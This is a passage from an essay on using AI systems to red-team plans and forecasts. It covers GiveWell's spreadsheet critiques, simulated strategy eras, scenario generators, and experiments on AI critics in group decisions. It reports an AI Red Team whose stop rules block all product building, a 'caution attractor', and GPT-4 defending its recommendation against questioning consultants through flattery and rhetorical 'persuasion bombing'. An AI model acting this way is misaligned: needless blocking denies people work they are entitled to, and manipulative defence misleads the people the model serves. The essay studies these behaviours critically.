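4. A Quantifier runs code on GiveWell's spreadsheet to show which number would change and how much the result would move.
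5. An "Adversarial Pair" of agents challenges the findings that remain.
6. A Synthesizer combines the results.

The design addresses GiveWell's main complaints. The Investigators are less likely to criticize data that GiveWell doesn't use, because they have information about which data it uses. They also don't need to invent sources, because finding sources is the Verifier's job. The design separates proposing faults from checking them more strictly than usual.

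The first run, on water chlorination, produced 31 findings. The Verifier passed 30, and 28 of those survived the adversarial stage, so Tsondo reported a success rate of about 90%, with no invented citations. Computing cost about $30, or just over a dollar per surviving finding. Tsondo rated four findings critical and three moderate.

The 90% is not comparable with GiveWell's 15%, because GiveWell's figure is the share of findings that its staff considered worth pursuing, while Tsondo's is the share that the system's own filters did not reject, so a filter that accepted everything would score 100%. Tsondo acknowledged that the filters might be too permissive. The refuter in *Veritas* rejected more than three-quarters of the findings it received. In results that Tsondo posted for three programmes, the pass rates were 84% for water, 82% for seasonal malaria drugs and 100% for bed nets. The bed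 net result is a reason to doubt the filters, especially since GiveWell had found little new to learn about nets.

A finding can also pass every check and still be of little use. Tsondo's first critical finding was that *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that causes diarrhoea, resists chlorine. GiveWell's *Water Quality Interventions* (2022) had already reported that chlorination has limited effect on this parasite. Tsondo noted that GiveWell's AI attacker had raised it too, but without a verified source or a link to a number in the spreadsheet. Adding those makes the finding easier to use, but it still isn't new, and GiveWell had specifically asked in its prompt for problems that its reports had missed.

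The disagreement over the success rate matters much more than the $30. GiveWell's staff took about an hour to review 15 findings, or four minutes each, so 28 findings would take them 112 minutes. That is four minutes of reading per useful finding if all 28 are useful, but about 27 minutes if only 15% are, which is not much less than with GiveWell's original method. Only GiveWell's staff or independent experts could settle which figure is closer, and they would have to rate the findings to do it. The $30 also leaves out the work Tsondo had to do to write separate rules for reading each of GiveWell's spreadsheets.

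Another forum reader asked whether the improvement came from the model, since Tsondo used Claude and GiveWell had preferred ChatGPT. Tsondo replied that any decent model would have produced the same result, and that Claude's main advantage was in writing and running code. That may be right, since GiveWell's staff had tried an earlier Claude model with their single prompt and had not found it better than ChatGPT. But Tsondo did not report running the system on ChatGPT. Running both methods on both models would separate the effect of the design from the effect of the model.

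A third objection was that GiveWell's published analysis might have leaked into the system's findings, either through Claude's training data or because the agents read it. Tsondo replied that the model's training data did end earlier but that this was irrelevant, because the system had found problems GiveWell's attacker had not, and that the Verifier had not consulted GiveWell. But the system also received GiveWell's reports and published AI findings. According to Tsondo, the AI findings were used only for comparison and for filtering out repeats, and the Investigators generated their findings independently. Even if so, the system was told about GiveWell's existing adjustments, an advantage that GiveWell's first prompt lacked. This makes the comparison less fair, but it is a strength in practice, since an organization should tell its attacker what it has already considered.

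Tsondo's most interesting result came from comparing the three programmes. GiveWell's spreadsheet for each one used fixed numbers for things that change over time, such as how many people keep using chlorine or how well an insecticide works, and a single average where groups of people might differ a lot. The two malaria models did not allow for mosquitoes or parasites adapting to the treatment. A team working on one programme at a time could easily miss these patterns.

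However, almost every spreadsheet simplifies the world in these ways, and a model used to critique three spreadsheets may produce the same objection each time. Tsondo accepted that some of the patterns might be deliberate choices. The objection becomes useful when the Quantifier shows that a more realistic number would change a grant. For example, if the share of households using chlorine falls from 60% to 40% over a programme's life, a fixed figure of 50% might give nearly the right total, while 60% would overstate it by a fifth.

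### What GiveWell did next

At the time of the trial, GiveWell suspected that a more complicated system would bring only marginal gains. It has since built a multi-agent system, which Phillips told Tsondo performs better than the method in GiveWell's original post. Most of its agents play different red-teaming "personas", and others control quality. Tsondo instead divided the work by giving agents different questions. The reported improvement supports Tsondo's view that the design matters, although Phillips gave no figures and newer models may account for some of it.

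In a podcast recorded on 21 August 2026, GiveWell reported more success with the narrower task of catching errors in its cost-effectiveness spreadsheets. It had developed and trained an AI model to do this with human oversight. Staff previously had to find these errors through tedious review, and the model has freed some of their time for other work. In 2025, the AI systems GiveWell used for red-teaming could not work effectively with those spreadsheets. GiveWell was still experimenting with AI critiques of its research, but reported "more limited success" with them.

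The audits of benchmarks suggest we should expect this difference. If a formula refers to the wrong cell, a reviewer can open the spreadsheet and confirm and correct the mistake in minutes. But if an attacker suggests that better housing explains some of the fall in malaria that GiveWell credits to bed nets, nobody can confirm it from the spreadsheet. GiveWell found this objection plausible but could not say whether better housing makes nets more or less effective. Phillips had predicted that a first AI attack would be worthwhile for almost every programme by the end of 2026. That already seems right for spreadsheet errors, but even a better attacker would leave GiveWell's researchers with most of the work of checking assumptions like the one about housing.

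## Scenario plans in simulations and foresight exercises

Suppose an attacker warns the hospital that care homes will stop accepting frail patients. GiveWell's staff could check some of their attacker's findings against studies or field reports, but the hospital can't yet check a prediction about the next ten years. It could wait to see what happens, but if it acts on the warning, it may prevent the problem, so the problem's absence wouldn't show that the attacker was wrong. The hospital also can't learn how its plan would have done in futures that don't happen.

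Researchers can test an AI attacker on old plans instead of waiting to see how current ones turn out. They could give it a company's strategy from 1990 and see whether it finds what later went wrong. But the model's training data includes decades of writing about those failures. If the attacker warns the company about the World Wide Web, it may have reasoned its way to the warning or remembered the outcome.

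Another option is to ask experienced red-teamers whether the AI attacker helped. In *Can Generative-AI (ChatGPT and Bard) Be Used as Red Team Avatars*, Garvey and Svendsen (2024) tried two early chatbots on foresight scenarios and called the results "somewhat disappointing". The chatbots refused some requests and needed so much careful prompting that the effort soon outweighed the value. That verdict is now mainly of historical interest, since a year later GiveWell needed about 15 minutes to set up each attack.

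### Fifty simulated years of strategy

Ghosh (2026), in *Frontier Autolab*, used history as the answer key and tried to measure how much the models remembered. A simulated technology company has to decide what business to be in at nine dates between 1990 and 2040. Language models play its sixteen roles, including a Red Team. Each era has five steps:

1. Three departments read a briefing limited to facts known at that date, and each proposes two strategies.
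2. The Red Team attacks every strategy.
3. The chief executive chooses what the company will become and what it will abandon.
4. A judge describes what happened next and scores the decision.
5. The judge adds lessons to a "Playbook", which the company must use in later eras, and writes the next briefing.

The judge compares the six decisions from 1990 to 2020 with history and the 2026 decision with the current market. It can assess the 2032 and 2040 decisions only for things like consistency and plausibility. For each historical era, it gives separate marks out of 10 for spotting the coming change, timing, choosing the right part of the market, courage, and avoiding hindsight. A 10 for avoiding hindsight means the judge saw no sign of knowledge from after the decision's date. Doubling the sum of the five marks gives a score out of 100.

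Ghosh ran the simulation four times in September 2026. The table shows average scores for the six historical eras, with and without the hindsight mark.

| Run | Model and setup | Score (of 100) | Points for avoiding hindsight (of 20) | Score without them (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5.5, new sessions for each memo, decision and judgement | 63.7 | 12.0 | 51.7 |
| 2 | Luna 6, one session for every role | 64.3 | 10.3 | 54.0 |
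| 3 | Luna 6, one session for every role | 62.3 | 10.3 | 52.0 |
| 4 | Luna 6, separate sessions for the departments and the Red Team | 66.0 | 14.7 | 51.3 |

There were only four runs, and they were not independent. The later runs probably had access to the first run's records, and the second reused several company names from the first. In every run, the same model played the company and judged it. The results are therefore more useful as a source of hypotheses than as measurements.

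In all 24 historical decisions, the judge gave a higher mark for spotting the coming change than for the choice of business, by an average of 1.9 points. In the first run's 1990 era, for example, a memo identified hypertext and an index across networks as the coming change, but the board chose to build an email gateway, which was closer to what the company already had. Central Command's planners similarly acknowledged their red team's alternatives and then hardly used them.

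### A critic that stops everything

In the fourth run, the Red Team had its own session through all nine eras. It attached numeric stop rules to the strategies, such as "stop if fewer than 3 of 10 support managers confirm recurring incidents". The board adopted these rules in every era. The company ran small manual trials and postponed writing software until the trials met their targets. Over fifty simulated years it moved from support records for office networks to evidence for payment disputes. It never built a product, but it got the highest average score.

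Ghosh calls this a "caution attractor", a stable state of inaction that counts as prudence in the scoring. Much of the high score comes from the mark for avoiding hindsight, because a company that makes few claims about the future can't reveal that it knows what happened. Without that mark, the cautious company falls from first place to last, although the gaps between scores are small.

The Red Team may not have caused all of this caution. The company's Playbook contained only lessons about testing ideas, while the other companies' Playbooks included lessons about markets and customers. Ghosh proposes a fair test that would repeat the simulation many times with and without a Red Team, but has not run it.

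Still, a simple example shows how a critic could have this effect. Suppose a company can try ten products, each of which costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of earning $10 million. If it tries all ten, two succeed on average, so it spends $10 million and earns $20 million. A red team that rejects every product with less than a 50% chance of success would stop all ten. This would avoid eight failures on average, and the red team would appear to have a perfect record if the judge counted only failures. But the company would give up an expected profit of $10 million.

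The hospital's setup has the same weakness. Its judge blocks the plan whenever a substantial finding raises the estimated need above 220 beds, but a crowded hospital with no new beds is worse off than one with 220 beds when it needs 224. The attacker should therefore estimate the harm from delay as well as the harm from each fault. The judge could also give every block an expiry date, after which the hospital must build or explain why waiting is still better.

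### Learning or remembering

In each run, the company scored 4 to 10 points higher on average in the last three historical eras than in the first three. But the hindsight marks fell as the scores rose, with a within-run correlation of −0.58. Lower marks mean that the judge saw more signs of later knowledge, so the higher scores may not mean that the Playbook was working.

Recall would explain both trends, because the models probably know the recent history of technology best. They could name winners more easily in later eras and lose only a few points for hindsight. Learning is also possible if later eras are harder to judge cleanly. Ghosh acknowledges that historical eras cannot settle whether the models recalled or learned.

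A briefing can also reveal the outcome without containing any later facts. The fourth run's 1990 briefing prominently featured a 1989 proposal for a hypertext system at CERN, the physics laboratory where the web began. The proposal was one of thousands of technical ideas at the time, but the model that selected it had been trained on text written after the web succeeded. Researchers could reduce this problem by using a complete document from the period, such as an issue of a trade magazine, instead of a model's selection of facts.

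The forecasts for 2040 have a different problem, which is that all four companies ended up in businesses dealing with accountability for the work of AI agents. One guaranteed the actions of agents that work without a human signature, two offered limited compensation when a delegated task goes wrong, and the cautious one sold evaluations. Ghosh interprets this agreement as a "model prior", an expectation already present in the models, rather than as strong evidence that this market is coming. Three of the companies ran on the same model, and those three had probably seen the first company's answer. Repeated estimates from one model mostly repeat its errors, and planners who run one model several times could just as easily mistake its biases for a robust forecast.

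### Making scenarios differ

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) generates varied scenarios with a logic program instead of a language model. An analyst lists the events that could happen, what each one requires and changes, and what each actor wants. The analyst also chooses the *drivers*, the uncertainties whose final values distinguish the scenarios, and sets a maximum number of events. The program then returns one story for every combination of driver values that it can reach within that limit.

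Each story must be plausible, so actors need reasons for what they do and events must connect. It must also be free of contradictions, change something the organisation cares about, and end differently from what the organisation already expects. Across the whole set, no two stories can end with the same driver values.

A simplified version of planning at the oil company Shell before the 1973 oil embargo shows how this works. The drivers are whether the exporters' cartel stays united and whether the region goes to war, which gives four combinations. When each scenario can have at most three events, the program finds two scenarios. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the importing country's economy grows. The program leaves out a united cartel at peace because Shell expected that, and a divided cartel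 at war because it takes more than three events to reach.

The hospital's original scenarios would do badly in these tests because all three end with enough beds. If the driver is whether the beds run out, the three scenarios count as one outcome, which the hospital already expects. An attacker can check any set of scenarios this way by ignoring the stories and comparing the endings.

Abdelwahed and colleagues tried the program on possible wars between six countries, starting from the situation on 1 January 2021. With up to five events allowed, it produced eight scenarios. Across them, five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war. Three of those five pairs actually fought in the following five years: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. None of the other ten pairs did. Five pairs picked at random would have included all three that fought about 2%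 of the time.

The program contained no record of events after 2020, but its designers already knew what had happened when they chose the countries, wrote the rules and decided what counted as a war, so hindsight may have influenced the result. The stories were also less accurate than the list of pairs. In the story that ends in war between Russia and Ukraine, for example, Ukraine first asks Iran for support against Russia.

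The program also cannot use an event that nobody listed. It searches the combinations thoroughly, but only within the analyst's view of what can happen. In a second test, on shipping through the Suez Canal, its scenarios included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from late 2023, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024. A language model could be useful here for suggesting missing events and challenging the rules, leaving the program to work out the combinations.

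### Playing the enemy

Other plans have to work against an opponent who is trying to defeat them. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests military plans in simulated air raids, in which bombers and fighters try to destroy a defended command centre. The simulator carries out the attackers' plan exactly as written while an opponent reacts to it, so the result depends on the plan and not on the attackers' improvisation. The opponent runs on a small language model trained on simulator records to predict where important aircraft will go.

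The researchers tested plans from three language models against this trained opponent, an opponent that used no model, and GLM-5, a general-purpose model without the training. Averaged over easy and difficult settings, the plans succeeded 34% of the time against the trained opponent, 40% against the one with no model and 71% against GLM-5. GLM-5 appears to have played far fewer games than the others, so it is uncertain how much weaker it is. Even so, the result is a reason to avoid asking a general chatbot to "play the enemy", because a weak opponent can make a bad plan look safe.

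Judging a plan by reading it was also less reliable than simulating it. Huang and colleagues had a language model and human experts each rank seven plans, then compared their rankings with the simulation's. The experts' ranking matched the simulation's except that the top two plans were swapped. The model ranked one plan fourth because it read well, but that plan led to severe losses in the simulation and came sixth. The rank correlation with the simulation was 0.96 for the experts and 0.82 for the model, though seven plans are too few for a firm comparison.

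The researchers did not let GLM-5 play against its own plans, because they thought self-evaluation would make the results ambiguous. This was reasonable for their purposes, but the experiment therefore can't show how much less effective an opponent is when it uses the same model as the planner. Such an opponent might expect the plan's moves and counter them well, or it might overlook the same possibilities as the planner.

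A red team playing the opponent looks for the best move within the simulator's rules, while one attacking its own side's assumptions asks whether those rules are true. In this simulator, fire from the fighters suppresses an air-defence unit for a set time, making it shoot more slowly and less accurately. The opponent can reposition its units, but it can't object that real crews would recover sooner. A red team attacking the assumptions would ask where the suppression time came from and calculate how short it could be before the plan fails. It would also point out that the simulator has only two dimensions, so it can't show a plan failing because of mountains. It therefore makes sense to attack the assumptions first, change the simulator where they are doubtful, and then bring in the opponent.

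The hospital depends on people with their own interests, even though it has no enemy. An AI system could play the care-home owner, while a separate attacker checks the assumption that care homes receive the same fee for every resident.

### Forecasts that few people have tested

Challenges to assumptions are especially rare in forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In a RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They found that a few models, mostly built by single teams or individuals, strongly influence expectations about when AGI will arrive. One is Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors (2020), which estimates the date partly from how much computing the human brain does. Estimates of that amount differ by factors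 of ten or more, but outside researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce such models or test how much each assumption affects the forecast.

Sarma and colleagues recommend independent stress-testing. Outside teams would rebuild the influential models, vary their main assumptions and list those assumptions side by side. Red teams would construct scenarios in which the models' predictions fail. Other researchers would build rival models with different structures, to test whether forecasts agree because they reflect something real or because the models share the same omissions.

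GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 drafted most of the review, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. They found false citations and outdated facts, but no sign that the errors leaned in one direction, and they acknowledge that the models might share blind spots. They recommend that forecasters be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, yet three of those organisations made the models that drafted the review. Checking citations would not reveal an argument that all three models had left out, but experts could look for such gaps by listing the most important considerations before they read the draft.

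### Tests that a model cannot remember

The best way to rule out memory is to use events that happen after a model's training data ends. Ghosh proposes adding an era of such events to the simulation, along with eras from an invented history of technology. The invented eras would also test the judge, because any hindsight it reports about a history that never happened must be a false alarm.

Testing on recent events is not enough if the attacker can search the web, because it could look up the outcome. It is safer to collect predictions before the outcome exists. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) did this with 30 technology projects raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website. All the projects had launched after the models' training data ended. The models and the human forecasters read the same anonymous summaries, and the researchers put the predictions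 in a public archive before the fundraising closed.

Each language model compared every one of the 30 projects with every other, in both orders, and predicted which would raise more money. These 870 comparisons produced a ranking from each model. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual results and put about 79% of pairs in the right order. Three investors with business-school training had correlations between 0.04 and 0.45, and the combined ranking from 346 managers had a correlation of 0.19. Memory cannot explain the models' lead, because there were no results for them to memorize.

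Combining models added very little. A ranking that pooled all the language models was less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, and the best pair reached 0.77, a gain well within chance. Most of the GPT-5 versions produced very similar rankings, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 between them, so adding another version provided little independent judgement. But an organisation has to choose its model before it knows the results. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 new projects, the order of the models correlated at only about 0.54 with their order in the first test, so choosing the previous best model is reasonable but not safe.

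The tournament measured forecasting and involved no red-teaming of plans, but researchers could adapt its design to compare red-teamers. Suppose a delivery company has 30 depots, and an AI model writes next month's plan for each. A fresh session of the same model and a model from another developer both red-team every plan, estimating the probability that it will miss its target and naming the assumption most likely to fail. The researchers then seal the findings for a month.

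At the end of the month, researchers could see which attacker had given higher probabilities to the plans that failed, and which had named the right assumptions. This would measure how much worse an attacker is at finding the author's natural errors when both are the same model, without relying on planted errors or remembered outcomes. The planners could not see the findings during the month, because they might fix the faults and make correct warnings look like false alarms. The test is therefore suitable only where failure does little harm, such as late parcels, and not for a hospital's emergency plan. Researchers would also need new plans for each generation of models, because the old results could end up in the training data.

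Even this test would cover only a month. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their study, where projects had short deadlines and no competitors or regulators reacted to the forecasters' choices. An attacker could predict very well which depot will run short of drivers and still fail to notice that the hospital's patients will be staying longer in ten years.

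## Whether people decide better when an AI argues against them

An attacker can find a fatal fault in a plan and still do no good, as happened with Central Command's red team, because someone with authority has to believe the finding and act on it. That person can also do harm by accepting a false finding and spoiling a sound plan.

Suppose the hospital's medical director reads an objection to the 220 beds. The director may feel challenged, may change the decision, and may end up with the right number of beds. None of these outcomes guarantees the next, and experiments on AI criticism often measure only one or two of them.

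Changing one's mind can easily make things worse. Suppose the director makes 100 yes-or-no decisions, 70 of them right, and an AI argues against every one. If the director gives in 20% of the time regardless of the merits, 14 right decisions become wrong and 6 wrong ones become right, so the total falls to 62. More generally, suppose a share *a* of first decisions is right, and the person abandons a share *r* of the right ones and a share *w* of the wrong ones. Accuracy then changes by:

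(1 − *a*)*w* − *ar*

If 70% of a director's initial decisions are right, the AI's criticism helps only when the director is more than 2.3 times as likely to abandon a wrong decision as a right one.

How people feel about AI advice is an even poorer guide to whether it improves their decisions. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), on personalized AI advisers, cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but the label didn't change their accuracy or how much they relied on the advice.

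### Arguing against the AI or against the group

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first experiment to put an AI devil's advocate into group decisions of this kind, and the experiment measured accuracy. Groups of two or three people predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction alone and then saw one from RiskComp, a statistical model. The group discussed the case by chat, and the majority's final view became its decision.

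The researchers had deliberately removed Black defendants with relatively few earlier crimes from RiskComp's training data. In the experiment, RiskComp was right in 37.5% of the cases involving such defendants and 62.5% of the others.

Some groups had no devil's advocate. The rest had one that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo and argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the group's initial majority. A static version posted three short critiques and nothing more. An interactive version read each message and challenged the reasoning in any that argued for the view it opposed.

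Across 350 people in 120 groups, only the interactive attack on RiskComp significantly raised accuracy compared with having no advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269). If groups get about 60% of cases right, that is roughly 7 percentage points, or one more correct decision for every two groups judging eight defendants each. The result only just reached significance and was one of four such comparisons, so it could well be due to chance.

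The gain also came mainly from the cases RiskComp had the right training for. No version of the advocate significantly reduced the groups' reliance on RiskComp's wrong predictions. Chiang and colleagues suggest the advocate might have done better with information about RiskComp's training data. It could then have told the groups which predictions to distrust, instead of asking in general terms whether the model was biased.

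Arguing against the majority had no significant effect. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5's arguments were not convincing enough, or that the criticism hurt people's confidence and made them less willing to talk. Newer models argue much better, but this improves decisions only if they mainly persuade people who are wrong.

People in the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest, at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in the groups where a static advocate argued against RiskComp. They also rated their teammates' contributions as less precise and less useful than people in groups without an advocate did. Chiang and colleagues think constant argument caused some discomfort. An office that judged AI advocates by staff ratings of their meetings might therefore drop the one that led to the most accurate decisions.

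### An ally for the junior member

Other experiments have looked mainly at how people experience the criticism. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, put one "junior" in an online chat with three "seniors" to choose an employee for promotion and a company for a contract. The instructions encouraged the seniors to prefer a stable option and the junior a more ambitious one. The seniors believed they would decide whether the junior got a bonus. In one of the two tasks, GPT-4o joined the chat and posted a counterargument after about every eight messages.

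*Voice for the Voiceless* describes a larger version of the experiment, with 96 participants in 24 groups. Half the groups got the same kind of counterarguments. In the other half, the junior could send the AI a private message, which it rephrased and presented as its own opinion.

| Juniors' average rating (of 7) | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI relaying the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
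| Satisfaction with the outcome | 3.8 | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| Psychological safety | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Feeling marginalized | 3.5 | 2.9 | 4.4 |

Juniors liked having an AI in the chat that also disagreed with the seniors. Having the AI relay the juniors' views was meant to protect them, but it made them feel less safe, partly because they watched the seniors dismiss their arguments. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it". Each AI condition had only 12 juniors, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

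Across all conditions, groups chose the seniors' preferred option about 80% of the time, and no group chose the company that juniors preferred. So the juniors who got counterarguments were more satisfied with a process in which they still had little influence. Neither option was objectively right, so the experiment cannot show whether the groups should have listened to the juniors. For the hospital, the results are a reason to pass a nurse's doubts to the board through an AI system only if the nurse's evidence goes with them.

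### Giving an answer or asking a question

An AI can challenge someone by stating what is wrong or by asking a question that leads them to notice it. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, compared similar approaches in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), a trial with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. Some participants had no AI, some could consult Gemini 2.5 Flash if they wanted to, and others had to send it at least one message before answering. Within this last group, the model gave some people direct advice. For the rest, it had instructions to withhold answers and ask questions such as "What are we assuming is true here from the start?"

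Each scenario had two versions, which differed in a detail that should not have affected the answer. In one scenario, participants had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then heard about a better room that was free. Some had paid $300 for the hotel and others only a $30 deposit, both nonrefundable. The table shows how much such details changed people's answers, so smaller numbers mean less bias.

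| Scenario | No AI | AI gave advice | AI asked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs: keeping the worse room after paying more for it | 29 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| Outcome bias: switching to a worse taxi route after one unlucky trip | 32 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| Anchoring: change in the median estimate of daily US births after seeing a random number | about 24,000 | about 2,000 | about 20,000 |
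| Decoy: rejecting a cheap subscription after seeing a pointless third option | 10 points | 30 points | 17 points |

Advice greatly reduced three of the four biases. The questions had no statistically significant effect on any of the four, but they did make people's answers to two similar moral dilemmas more consistent.

In the decoy scenario, Gemini correctly explained that the third option was there to push people towards the expensive subscription, but then called that subscription the most logical choice. The advice seems to have helped when it was right and done harm when it was wrong, which suggests that people were following it more than reasoning with it. When they later faced similar problems without the AI, those who had used it showed no less bias than those who hadn't.

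These results are less reliable than the sample size suggests. Only 70% of the people who had to get advice and 65% of those who had to answer questions finished the survey, compared with 94% of those with no AI. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, this difference could greatly weaken or even reverse some of the effects.

Still, the trial gives some support for findings that include an answer. If a finding only asks "Have you considered patients with long stays?", the medical director has to work out whether those patients matter. The director can act on a finding that says "The code deletes 224 patients, and restoring them raises the average stay to at least 5.6 days." A checker can also test that claim, which matters because people may follow a wrong answer just as readily as a right one.

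### When the author defends its plan

Many people test an AI-written plan by arguing with the model that wrote it. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues, examines how the model responds. Walsh summarizes the study in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. The researchers followed 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group (BCG) who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. They logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the model's replies.

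When consultants questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 first produced more statistics in support. If they persisted, it apologized, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. Further questions brought a wider mix of claims about its credibility, logical arguments and attempts to build rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". (Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the sample as 244 consultants. The 72 are probably the ones who tried to check the model's answers.)

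A count of the model's tactics does not show how many consultants made a worse decision because of them. Downes (2026) objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the business case may not have a correct answer, in which case defending a recommendation is reasonable. But there is other evidence that GPT-4 could mislead consultants. In an experiment described by the BCG Henderson Institute, people who used GPT-4 for a business problem beyond its abilities did 23% worse than people without it. Even participants who had been warned that it might be wrong did not challenge its output.

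A model can also give in too easily. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested nine models by arguing with them for three rounds. On difficult knowledge questions, GPT-4o kept its correct answer only 27% of the time after misleading arguments, and the other models did worse. Yet on questions about safety, GPT-4o resisted valid corrections.

If a model abandons good and bad claims at similar rates when challenged, its concessions are very weak evidence that a claim is bad. Suppose a model writes a plan with 100 assumptions, 20 of them faulty, and someone disputes them all. If the model gives up 73% of the sound assumptions and 90% of the faulty ones, it abandons about 58 sound ones and 18 faulty ones. Only 24% of the abandoned assumptions are faulty, barely more than the 20% in the whole plan.

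The AI that wrote the plan can still raise useful objections to it, as long as the hospital checks them against the admissions records, outside the chat. The hospital should not treat the AI's defence or apology as evidence of whether an objection is true.

Randazzo and colleagues also recommend checking facts outside the chat and using separate AI systems to criticize the output. A separate attacker has no earlier answer to defend, but if the medical director argued with it, it could become just as persuasive in defending a false finding. The director should therefore read the finding alongside the checker's evidence and send any further questions to the checker.

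### Experiments that count correct decisions

Several experiments from 2026 measure whether people reach the right answer, although the AI does not always argue against them. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), a language model guided the discussion. Without it, 15 of 46 groups (33%) reached the correct decision. Two versions of the facilitator were tested, one working at the individual level and the other at the group level, and with each version 26 of 46 groups (57%) decided correctly. The improvement for the two versions combined was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

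This gain of 24 percentage points is much larger than the one Chiang and colleagues found, but the tasks were too different to compare directly. It raises the possibility that an AI critic helps mainly by making people discuss a problem more thoroughly, which a facilitator can do without opposing anyone. In Chiang's experiment, the groups with the interactive attack on RiskComp wrote about 200 more words than the groups with no advocate. Researchers could test this possibility by giving some groups a facilitator and others an attacker on the same task. They could also vary whether the attacker runs on the model that wrote the plan, which none of these experiments did.

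Another approach is to have two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) gives the usual rationale that keeping up a consistent deception should be harder than exposing one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measured how accurate people's decisions were after debate and after other arrangements, including group discussion. As its title indicates, debate helped people but not weaker models. An office that wants to save money should therefore be wary of using a small model as the judge.

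People may also do better if they never hear the AI's argument. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) used ten datasets to compare ordinary AI advice with a system in which a person and an AI decide separately. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie by solving the problem independently. This system was more accurate because people seldom changed their minds when correct advice contradicted them, while independent tiebreakers tended to side with the AI when it was right.

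Suppose the AI is right 77% of the time, as it was across these datasets, each person is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The first person and the AI agree on the right answer in 54% of cases. They disagree in 39%, and the second person gets 70% of those right, which adds 27% of all cases. The total is 81%, better than the AI or either person alone. For a disputed finding, the hospital could likewise have a second manager work out the bed requirement without knowing what the attacker or the medical director had concluded.

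However, when the AI was wrong, people's independent choices tended to match it. When they match, there is no tie, so nobody calls in the second person. People who received advice were better at rejecting the AI's mistakes, although such cases were less common. An attacker could be most useful here, because it can object even when the person and the AI agree. Chiang's devil's advocates could do this whenever a group and RiskComp made the same mistake, but they did not significantly reduce the groups' reliance on its wrong predictions.
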